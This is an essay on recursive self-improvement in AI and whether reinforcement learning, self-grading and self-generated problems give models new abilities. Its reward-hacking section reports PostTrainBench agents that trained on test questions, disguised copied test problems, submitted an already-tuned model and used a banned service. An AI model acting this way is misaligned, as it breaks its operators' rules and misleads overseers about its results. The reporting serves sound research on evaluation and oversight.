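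During the run, the system detected that its internal score was reaching record highs without any gain on the leaderboard, and began to treat high internal scores as a warning. It could make this impressive correction only because it had an outside score to compare with. People had also chosen the objective and limited the range of methods it could try. Its developers don't claim it as evidence of RSI. By the four tests, the changes persisted and the system supplied much of the judgment within the run, but nobody showed that the resulting model was better at training models.

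### Diluting the term and moving the bar

Some people complain that the term is losing its meaning. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* reserves "true RSI" for an AI that understands its own workings and modifies itself directly. Such a system might find that its working memory was too small for research and enlarge it. An AI that does research on today's models is working with a black box. It may see that a model loses track of long tasks but not know how to fix that, so it has to train a successor and hope it does better. Others expect companies to start calling ordinary memory features RSI, which would make a warning about an intelligence explosion sound like one about a product update.

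The opposite complaint is that sceptics add a new requirement whenever an AI system meets the last one. On this view, models already use their own outputs to improve their later outputs, and the new requirements let sceptics avoid admitting it. Sceptics would once have required that models write their own code. Now that models write most of the code at some companies, sceptics require research taste or full autonomy.

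Both complaints have some basis. The LessWrong definition of seed AI required self-rewriting code. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its agent code, so read literally, it met that requirement in 2025. Hardly anyone was as impressed as the definition would suggest, because the definition also included an expected effect, a climb to human level and beyond, which did not follow. Critics can fairly ask for that climb now, but they should admit that self-written code turned out to be a poor sign of it.

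Yudkowsky set out the requirement for a better improver long before large language models existed. Lermen's requirement of direct self-modification is harder to defend as the original meaning, because Good's machine only had to design better machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that the feedback can run through a combination of agents, people, evaluators and computers. It also warns that AI doing more work doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process, which counts against the loosest use of the term.

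### The disagreements that remain

Thickstun and Toner would have little to disagree about if everyone used "AI-assisted research" for work that people direct and "fully automated research" for work that they don't. Both think that companies use AI heavily to build AI, and neither claims that the companies have removed people from the process. The dispute over whether the training cycle "is" RSI would mostly disappear too, since Gwern could be right that better models produce better training data while Anthropic is right that no model yet develops its successor alone.

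Lermen's distinction would still matter if we used different terms, because it comes with a prediction. He expects research on black boxes to go wrong more easily, for instance when a new generation of models learns to cheat in training environments that its less capable predecessors designed. This prediction might be false, and we can't find out by choosing a definition of recursive self-improvement.

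A definition also cannot settle whether training on a model's own answers adds abilities the model lacked, or whether models can set and mark their own work in fields without an answer key. The largest disagreement is about what happens after full automation. Cotra thinks parity would speed up AI progress so much that supremacy would follow within a year. Naam also expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but he expects diminishing returns to prevent runaway progress unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

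## Does training on its own answers give a model new abilities?

Whether training gives a model a new ability depends on how likely the model was to find a solution beforehand. If it solved a problem once in 50 attempts and now solves it 40 times in 50, training has made a rare success common. If it would have needed ten billion attempts before training, the ability is new for all practical purposes. In the strictest sense, training can't make an impossible solution possible, because a language model already gives every possible text some probability. But that probability can be too small to count as an ability. Picking 200 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 would produce one particular answer about once in 10^895 tries.

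If training only makes rare successes common, each base model has a limited set of solutions to draw on, and more rounds on the same base will eventually stop helping. That set can grow if training also produces new solutions.

### Sharpening

Researchers call the first process sharpening, because it moves probability onto answers that the model already ranks well. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analysed it for a model that gets no outside feedback. In their explanation, such a model can improve because it can often recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one. A basic result in information theory implies that a model can't create information by training on its own outputs, but the training makes its existing knowledge easier to use.

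In their definition, a sharpened model responds to a question x with roughly

the answer y that maximises r(y | x)

where r is a score that the original model gives its own answers. The simplest choice of r is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer.

A model doesn't always give its most probable answer, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with token A (60%) or token B (40%). A leads to three answers with equal chances, and B leads to only one. A model that always takes the likeliest next token starts with A and ends up with an answer that has a 20% chance, although the answer through B has a 40% chance. Huang and colleagues prove that if a single answer has more than half the probability, taking the likeliest token at each step will find it. They also tested seven models on six tasks, sampling 50 answers to each question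 and keeping the one the model scored highest. This often beat taking the likeliest token each time, and fine-tuning on the kept answers built some of the gain into the model.

Sharpening a model towards its best answers takes more samples when the base model gives those answers less probability. For any method that only samples from the base model and reads off probabilities, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average of one divided by that probability. A best answer that turns up once in 5,000 samples therefore takes about a hundred times as many samples to sharpen towards as one that turns up once in 50. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can, in theory, escape this limit.

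If a model's most likely answer is wrong, sharpening by its own score would reinforce the mistake. RLVR adds a grader with an answer key, which can reward a correct answer even when it is rare. The grader supplies information that the model lacked, so the result from information theory doesn't limit RLVR. But the grader can only reward a correct answer if the model produces one.

### When the base model catches up

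Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR does more than make rare successes common. They gave trained models and their base models many attempts at the same problems. If training adds new solutions, the trained model should have a higher pass@k however large k gets. If training only makes rare solutions common, the base model should catch up as k grows.

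The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on six benchmarks that ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024. Each model got up to 128 attempts per problem on some benchmarks and up to 1,024 on others. The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming problems and questions about images.

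They also trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others along the way:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt (%) | Training problems, 256 attempts (%) | New problems, 1 attempt (%) | New problems, 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
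| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came in the first 150 training steps. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts kept falling, so further training lost some rare solutions while adding little accuracy.

Results on individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed, but failed four that the base model had solved.

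By contrast, a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, by training it on R1's answers, stayed clearly ahead of its own base model at every k tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can add reasoning patterns that the student lacked. But R1 was built on a far larger base model, and a model that learns from its own slower answers has no such outside source. On this evidence, new solutions would enter the training cycle mainly when the company moves to a better base model.

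Salvaggio links to this study when he credits RLVR with recent "capacity improvements". Scores did improve, but Yue and colleagues argue that capacity, meaning the set of problems a model can ever solve, did not. On the website for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they say that larger models and more data might change the outcome, and in their NeurIPS slides they write that training will "rarely expand" the boundary of what a model can solve. In their own data, the model trained with one of the six algorithms they compared scored slightly higher than the base model on all three problem sets when each model had 256 attempts per problem. The lead on the new problems was 0.6 points, or about five problems out of 821, so it could easily be noise.

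### Lucky guesses and useless successes

Lucky guesses inflate the base models' scores but don't explain why they overtake the trained models. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find it within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and a large k could make a weak model look capable. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On a set of school word problems, the base model had solved 25 such questions and produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, it had done so in five of six clear cases. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing hardly works because the code has to pass every test.

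A harder objection is that a success found once in thousands of attempts may be worthless. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that their model, trained with reinforcement learning, solved four AIME problems that its starting model didn't, with 64 attempts each. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, which solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. Without an answer key, no one would have had a good way to pick the right answer out of thousands, since a majority vote would almost certainly choose a wrong one. Yue and colleagues reply that they use pass@k to measure a model's potential rather than its usefulness. That is fair, but then the claim that the base model could already solve a problem doesn't imply that anyone could have used it to get the answer.

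Training evidently teaches a model, in part, to present answers in the form the grader expects, so some of the gain with one attempt may not come from better reasoning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base model's scores rose on every benchmark when the grader accepted a correct answer marked anywhere in the response.

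### Gains hidden by losses

Chen and colleagues also make the best case that Yue's measurements miss real gains. They trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model for 20 passes through one problem set, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the model's average score on two harder benchmarks barely rose with one attempt per problem, from 37.3% to 37.7%, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

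Their explanation starts from the pass@k formula. If a model gets a problem right once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly get it right at least once in 256. More training on that problem can barely improve the score for 256 attempts, but it still narrows the range of answers the model tries. Because most training goes to problems like this, the score at large k should fall even if the model is also learning to solve new problems.

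Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable early in training, but a larger number of problems stopped being solvable. The researchers then trained only on problems where all eight attempts failed. GRPO provides no training signal on such problems, so they penalised each failed answer, which left more probability for answers the model hadn't tried. The trained model's score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

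The same weakness in pass@k affects this evidence. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average still has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model may therefore have had a small chance of solving some of the "unsolvable" problems, which training then increased, and the trained model may still have had a small chance of solving some of the "lost" ones. The full method, which concentrates on problems the model seldom or never solves, also brought only a modest improvement. On AIME 2025, the share solved within 256 attempts rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the model roughly matched its base. Still, the results show that the losses depend on how engineers train the model and aren't inevitable with RLVR.

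It also suggests a problem with Yue's training run. With 128 problems per step and 450 steps, the model would have seen each of its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, far more often than R1-Zero saw its own. Chen's account predicts the largest losses when a small set of problems is repeated heavily. R1-Zero also made more than eleven times as many attempts in total as Yue's model.

In 2025 a group at Nvidia tried longer training on a wider range of tasks in *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and following instructions, and they periodically reset the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift. They reported that the trained model beat its base on many tasks across a wide range of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, including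 on some tasks where the base had failed every time. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) contrasts this claim with a group of studies that describe reinforcement learning as amplifying what the base model already does.

ProRL and Yue's study may both be right about their own cases. Much of a base model's pretraining text is mathematics and code, so thousands of samples from the model will include most of the solutions in those areas that a small amount of training could find. The model has more to learn from unfamiliar puzzles. ProRL's starting model had also been distilled from R1, a much stronger model, so the study's results can't show what a small model could achieve without such a teacher.

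### Combining old skills

A model that can do two things separately may be unable to do one after the other. If reinforcement learning teaches it to combine them, it has gained an ability even though neither part is new.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this question with artificial rules for changing strings of letters, so that the model couldn't have learned the combinations from the web. In an invented example, one rule reverses a word and another doubles each letter, so together they turn "cat" into "ttaacc". The model first learned the individual rules, and reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers to problems that combined two of them. Afterwards the model could handle combinations it hadn't trained on, including chains of more than two rules, which Yuan and colleagues call new skills.

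*OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer in mathematics. It trained models on pairs of skills separately, then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, so they should have scored at least 48% on the combined problems if the two parts were independent. In almost all cases, however, they failed to apply the skills to these problems. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy from the one they had learned, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

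The choice of training problems probably explains much of the difference, because Yuan's model was trained to combine rules while OMEGA's models were trained on each skill alone. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills was not always enough for a model to solve the combined tasks.

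Practice at combining skills may not be enough either. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems in which each part uses the previous part's result. Before reinforcement learning, one model trained on some worked examples with two parts, and another trained only on the separate skills. Both then did reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The first model improved substantially, but the second didn't improve at all. A plausible reason is that the second model never got a long problem right by chance, so there were no correct answers to reward. The researchers say the result is in tension with Yuan's finding.

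*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) is a theoretical study whose conclusion fits these results. Training on final answers alone can efficiently teach a model to combine steps when getting an intermediate step right clearly raises the chance of a correct final answer. Without that advantage, training may settle on a worse way of combining them, and in some cases the quality of the base model determines which happens.

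A model's learned ability to combine skills can be quite specific. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3 and 7 can make 20 as (3 + 7) × 2. Training taught the model to solve problems with more numbers than it had practised on, and to build expressions with shapes it hadn't seen. It learned balanced expressions before deeply nested ones, and it stayed unreliable when the nesting was on the right-hand side.

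The method also seems to help ordinary reasoning models. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combined existing problems into new ones, partly because a model learns nothing more from problems it always solves. Models with 4 to 30 billion weights improved more when trained on the combined problems than on the original ones.

These studies show that reinforcement learning can produce new solutions, not just make old ones more frequent. But most of them use artificial tasks or small models, and in most of the successes, the model could already combine skills a little or got enough partial credit for each correct step to learn how.

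### What solved open problems show

None of these experiments tested the best models of 2026. Yue and colleagues came closest, with a preliminary check of Magistral Medium, a model they describe as near the frontier, which the French company Mistral trained with RLVR alone. They report the same pattern as in the smaller models, but one such comparison is weak evidence about systems trained with far more computation, on many more kinds of tasks, and often with tools.

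Those systems have solved problems that no person had solved. Patel's example is the OpenAI system that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The model can't have copied a published solution, because there wasn't one, but that doesn't prove that its training took it far beyond its base model.

That doesn't follow, because the 88 hours are test-time compute, and outsiders don't know how many attempts the system made in parallel, how it checked them, or what kind of training came before. To find out what reinforcement learning added, someone would have to give the base model the same tools, time and checks, and only OpenAI can do that. Even the term "base model" has become less clear, since pretraining text now includes answers written by earlier reasoning models, as it did for DeepSeek. Published successes also leave out the failures, which far outnumbered the solutions in the Erdős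 test that Clark describes.

The solved problems do rule out the way people sometimes read Yue's result, taking "bounded by the base model" to mean "bounded by what people have already written". A base model can combine ideas in ways that nobody has written down, and some of those combinations may solve open problems. So a model could stay within the limits of its base model and still do new mathematics.

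### Why sharpening may be enough

Sharpening can help most on long problems. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, each step succeeds independently, and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 13% of the time. A proof that was almost impossible to find by sampling is now easy to find, even though the model could already take every step. It could have become more reliable by practising on much shorter problems.

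Mistakes do less harm in real proofs, because a model can notice them and go back. Yue's trained models also rarely solved anything that their base models couldn't, so this effect must have been small on contest problems, which have fairly short solutions. It should matter more on longer tasks.

A problem that the base model could already solve occasionally can still become useful for training, as long as it becomes solvable within the number of attempts the company can afford. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on a harder one from once in 5,000 attempts to once in ten, the next round can train on the correct answers, even though the model has gained no new ability by Yue's definition.

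Yue's experiments also left much room for sharpening. Across the six algorithms, the trained models' scores with one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. A method that closed this gap would more than double the one-attempt score on new problems, even if it produced no solutions that the base model couldn't already find in 256 attempts.

The narrowing that Yue and Chen both measured is a more serious threat to the cycle than the lack of new solutions. Each round depends on rare successes from the one before, and training that makes some of them common can make the model lose others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore proposes that engineers treat preserving rare solutions, sharpening reliable ones and discovering new ones as three separate jobs. In its experiments on one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks,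 most of its method's advantage came from not losing the ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve. A company could also start each round from the original base model and train it on everything collected so far, so that solutions lost in one round would still be available in the next.

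## Can a model supply its own problems and grades?

Training can reward a rare success only if something identifies it as a success. In most of those experiments, people wrote the problems, and an answer key or a program checked the results. If a model could both write the problems and check the results, a company could keep the training cycle going by buying more chips, and the shortage of graders that worried Nesov would matter much less. Researchers have tried training models without human graders, without human-written problems and, in a few cases, without either.

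### Why checking can be easier than solving

A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check, because checking just means confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. A model may likewise recognise a correct solution that it rarely produces.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage as the generation-verification gap:

gap = average score of the answers a grader keeps − average score of all the answers

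If a correct answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, the gap is a difference in accuracy. A gap of zero means the grader does no better than picking at random. Otherwise, one round of training should improve the model by at least the size of the gap, minus whatever the model loses by imitating the kept answers imperfectly.

The gap depends heavily on how often the model is right to begin with. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers but also accepts 10% of wrong ones. If a share p of all answers is correct, the share of correct answers among those it keeps is

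0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Correct before grading (p) | Correct among kept answers | Gap | Correct among kept answers if the grader accepts only 1% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 40 points | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 40 points | 91% |
| 1% | 8% | 7 points | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 points | 8% |

At p = 1%, 10,000 attempts include 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The grader keeps 90 of the correct answers and 990 of the wrong ones, so a model that trains on them mostly learns mistakes. An answer key rarely accepts a wrong final answer, which is why RLVR can use a success that occurs once in a thousand attempts. A model that grades its own work needs to be much more accurate on hard problems than on easy ones, but it will probably be less accurate on them.

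Song and colleagues had base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and then grade them. On school and competition mathematics, using the grades to select answers usually improved accuracy for the medium and large models, but not for the smallest. Models can't reliably check facts they don't know. On trivia, the largest Qwen2 model answered 41% of questions correctly, and grading its own answers added less than one percentage point.

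On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, grading raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to about 26%, but it didn't help the smaller Qwen2 models. Checking a sudoku is computationally easy, but it still takes some careful reasoning, and the smaller models couldn't do it. So whether checking is easier than solving depends on the model as well as the task.

The researchers also let models grade one another. The gap widened when the grader was stronger and narrowed when the solver was stronger, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. This is a problem for the company with the best model, which has no stronger model to use as a grader.

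Finally, Song and colleagues repeated the whole process on school mathematics. Within two or three rounds the gap had fallen almost to zero, about equally fast in models of 7 billion and 72 billion weights. When given many attempts at each problem, the models also solved fewer problems than they had before the process. They suspect that the models had rejected rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. The result shows that a simple loop can stop producing gains within a few rounds, but it doesn't rule out better loops, because these models date from 2024 or earlier and didn't reason at length.

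### Grading without an answer key

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, asked whether a model that had already been through reasoning training could improve further from questions alone. They took about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming from an existing collection and threw away the answers. The model wrote up to eight solutions to each question, then put every solution through three checks:

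- It looked only at the solution, guessed what the question had been, and compared its guess with the real question. This catches solutions that answer something else.
- It searched the solution for false claims, wrong arithmetic and faulty logic.
- It judged whether the solution was complete and fully correct.

In the strictest version, each of the three checks ran five times, and the model then trained on the solutions that passed all 15 runs.

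Requiring all 15 verdicts to accept a solution can make a poor grader much stricter. If each verdict accepted a bad solution half the time, and the errors were independent, only about one bad solution in 33,000 would pass. But the verdicts come from the same model, so a single misconception could make them all wrong. The rule also discards good solutions. If each verdict accepts a correct solution 95% of the time, again with independent errors, only 46% of correct solutions pass. Lee and Liang found that strict grading could leave too little training material unless the model wrote several solutions to each question.

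The model with 4 billion weights gained 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming, averaged over two tests in each subject. The paper's abstract reports larger gains because it adds the two tests together. Models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights also improved on average. The trained models needed one call per problem, while applying the same checks at test time could take 168 calls and scored higher in only one of six comparisons.

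The grading's contribution is less clear. In programming it was essential, since training on ungraded solutions made the model worse. In mathematics, training on ungraded solutions brought an average gain of 3.8 points on the four tests that Lee and Liang used to choose between versions of a model, compared with 5.0 points with the strictest grading. The difference was larger on the two final tests, but those results are noisy. On AIME 2026, using five votes per check instead of three raised the gain from 1.7 points to 10, a difference of about two and a half problems on a 30-problem exam.

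Lee and Liang ran only one round, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that such loops run out after two or three.

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) tried to build a better grader. A solver writes a solution, and a grader either accepts it or explains what is wrong so the solver can revise it, for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained grader, the grades kept rising from round to round while accuracy stalled, because the solver's revisions satisfied the grader without solving the problem.

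Their remedy relies on flaws being easier to find with a correct solution alongside. They showed the model an attempt together with a reference solution and had it write feedback. They then trained the same model to give that feedback without seeing the reference, and rewarded it for correct verdicts.

The tests used an 8-billion-parameter model and problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. After 20 rounds of revision, the model reached 27.4% accuracy with the trained grader and 20.6% with the untrained one. On science questions that the model had failed in all its earlier attempts, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0% with the trained grader and reached only 2.1% with the untrained one.

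Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver inside this process. They started from a version that ordinary RLVR had stopped improving, and rewarded it when its final revision was correct. Its first-attempt accuracy without a grader rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of extra training with ordinary RLVR produced no improvement.

In one variant, the solver acted as its own grader and never saw a reference solution. Its first-attempt accuracy, averaged over the hard and hardest problems, rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% for the version with the trained grader. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on reference solutions. The model did the explaining itself, but every reward still depended on an answer key.

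### Problems written by models

Two projects from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, had models invent their own training problems. In Absolute Zero, one model proposes programming tasks and solves them, and a computer runs the code to see whether the solution works. In R-Zero, a "Challenger" writes questions for a "Solver", and the Solver's most common answer serves as the answer key.

Running the code brings in information from outside the model, as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero, but a majority vote doesn't. If the Solver gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40%, the vote marks the wrong answer as correct, and training makes that answer more common. This becomes more likely as the questions get harder. R-Zero keeps only questions on which the Solver's answers partly agree. This removes questions on which the answers are too scattered to be useful,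 but it can't detect a mistake that many of the attempts share.

A successor from August 2026 also updates the grader and isn't limited to questions with a definite answer. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train a Challenger, a Solver and a Judge in turn:

1. The Challenger writes tasks and earns more when the Judge gives the Solver's answers low scores. Penalties discourage repetitive or malformed tasks.
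2. The Solver answers a new batch of tasks several times each. The system keeps the tasks whose answers vary most in score, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal scores, and the Solver trains on those.
3. The Judge trains on pairs of answers. It doesn't choose the better one itself. In some pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. In others, an answer built up from separate subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single go.

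A Judge that never changes can only train the Solver toward the preferences it already has, so training stops helping once the Solver satisfies them all. Updating the Judge addresses this limit. Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero beat earlier methods by an average of 4.2 points on eleven tests with definite answers and 8.0 on three without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods got worse after two. J-Zero did worse when its Judge was frozen.

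The "zero" in the name refers to the data in the loop. The Judge began as a reward model with 8 billion weights that other developers had already trained to score answers, so the system started with considerable ability to judge them. The rules for the pairs are also assumptions. A report assembled from separately written parts may be more complete than one written all at once, but a poem assembled that way could easily be worse. The Judge might also learn to recognise the Challenger's style instead of poor quality. The gains suggest that the assumptions held often enough to help on these tests, with models of 4 and 8 billion weights.

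In formal mathematics, a proof checker can do the grading, so the remaining difficulty is inventing good theorems to prove. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are sufficiently well connected to one another. Even a system that finds new theorems by taking random steps from old ones would then achieve this growth. But in practice, models that write problems drift towards artificially complicated theorems. For example, adding zero to both sides of an equation five times produces a new statement but no new mathematics, and a simple count of proved theorems would still include it.

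*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) addresses this drift by having the same model play a third role, the "Guide". The Guide scores each invented problem on how natural it is and how relevant it is to a set of unsolved target problems. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-weight model solved more problems than a 671-billion-weight model given four attempts at each. However, the target problems gave the loop a direction, so the model didn't have to find one itself.

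Outside formal mathematics, invented problems can look more varied than they are, which *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the "diversity illusion". A model may write questions about apples, trains and pencils that all require the same division. Existing methods compare the wording of questions within one batch, so they miss skills that are repeated in different words and topics that return in later batches. According to *R-Diverse*, training on self-generated problems often collapses after early gains.

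None of these systems ran without outside help:

| System | Source of problems | What decides the grade in training | What people or earlier systems supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verified Distillation | An existing collection | The model's own checks | The questions, the grading instructions, and tests with known answers for choosing the final version |
| Self-Trained Verification | An existing collection | An answer key, while the model supplies feedback | The problems and final answers, and reference solutions for training the grader |
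| Absolute Zero | The model | Running the code | The programming language and the software that runs it |
| R-Zero | The model | A majority vote | The rules for rewarding and selecting questions |
| J-Zero | The model | The Judge | The Judge's starting weights and the rules for the pairs |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | The model, steered by the Guide | A proof checker | The target problems and the proof checker |

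All six also started from a model pretrained on a large amount of text, and their developers used existing benchmarks to test whether the method worked.

### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models degenerate when each generation trains on the previous generation's output. Rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in a collection of 1,000 mentions a certain disease. A model trained on the collection learns the correct rate and writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is about 37% (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't learn about the disease, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

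That same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that this happens when each new dataset replaces the old one. If developers keep the original human data and add the model's output to it, the disease stays in the data and performance doesn't collapse. AI companies have no reason to delete their human data, so this is a strong reply to Hackaday's claim that collapse is inevitable.

Filtering the output is the other common remedy. A reliable grader keeps errors from building up over the rounds, but it can't restore content that has already been lost. A bad grader makes the loss worse by rejecting correct answers that look unusual, which is probably what happened when Song and colleagues repeated their self-grading. Model collapse is therefore a weak objection to a training cycle that keeps its human data and uses answer keys, and a better one to a cycle where only the model judges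 its work.

### Reward hacking

A loop can also fail because the model gets very good at earning high grades. The fine-tuning benchmark *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the clearest evidence, because its agents do the work of an AI developer. It gave each agent internet access and ten hours on one processor to tune a small base model. The rules banned training on the test questions and submitting a different model. A language model then inspected each run for cheating, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

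Some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions or copying them into training data that they labelled as synthetic. In one case, an agent made superficial changes to copied test problems, apparently to hide where they came from. After its own training attempts failed, one agent handed in a model that the original developers had already tuned. Another noted that it wasn't allowed to use a certain paid service to write training data, made no progress for hours, and then used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was probably no longer in the agent's working memory by then.

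The main audit produced 23 flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2%, and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. The evidence is weak for the correlation Rank and colleagues see between ability and rule-breaking, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. The inspecting model may also have missed violations or reported false ones. *PostTrainBench* appeared in March 2026, and by November *TrainExplorer* (2026) was running newer agents on the same benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores and flag counts don't describe the best current agents.

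These agents generally knew the rules. Several wrote that they had to avoid the test data, and most of the time they did. Because they sometimes didn't, somebody has to check whether an agent followed the rules. If an AI agent develops the next model and can access the test, a rising score might mean only that the new model has memorised the answers.

### Work that has no quick check

An essay can't be tested by running it, as code can, so a model usually grades it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular task. A rubric for health advice, for example, might require the answer to explain when to see a doctor. People can write the criteria once instead of marking every answer, and a model can also draft the criteria.

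A rubric covers only the qualities its writers thought to include. One PostTrainBench agent read the marking criteria for a health test and wrote training data to match them. Students who study a mark scheme do something similar, and may learn a lot from it. But the score then measures how well the model meets the listed criteria, and its advice may have improved much less.

PostTrainBench also shows what agents achieved under different kinds of grading. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over the four base models:

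| Test | Grader | Untrained model shown a few examples (%) | Model trained by the agent (%) | Developers' own tuned models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | Exact match | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | Exact match | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Exact match | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Health advice | A model with a rubric | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | A model comparing answers | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |

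The agent achieved almost nothing on health advice and creative writing, but it did no better in mathematics, where answers can be checked exactly, so these results don't show that open-ended work is the obstacle. The agent's large gain came on a narrow task that depends heavily on producing the right format. A quick check evidently helps only if the agent also knows how to teach the skill, and ten hours with a small model may not be enough to teach it.

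J-Zero's 8-point gain is better evidence that a model can improve at open-ended tasks with a grader that learns alongside it. But single answers to single prompts are among the easier open-ended tasks, and a research decision may take months to prove right or wrong. Anthropic's test of research judgement gave the grading model each session's outcome, an advantage like the reference solutions that Wu and Raghunathan gave their grader. A company could collect thousands of past decisions, wait for the results and train a grader on both.

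This could work, but nobody has shown that it does. Wu and Raghunathan say it is an open question whether their method extends to open-ended reasoning. Hindsight is also a poorer guide than a reference solution, because it shows only what happened after the researchers' decision. The grader still has to guess what would have followed from the alternatives.

Grading takes longer when the task is a long project. Sixteen attempts at an arithmetic problem take seconds, but sixteen attempts at a three-month project take four years of work in total. It is also hard to tell from the final result which of the project's hundreds of decisions made it succeed or fail. Breaking the project into subtasks, as J-Zero does on a small scale, gives useful feedback sooner if someone can tell in advance which subtasks matter and whether doing them well will make the whole project good.

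### Whether the skills carry over

A company wouldn't need graders for open-ended work if practice at mathematics and code improved everything else. Models can carry some skills from one subject to another. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) credits Absolute Zero with strong transfer to mathematics, although it trained only on programming tasks it generated itself. But the two subjects are similar, since both have definite answers and reward careful step-by-step work.

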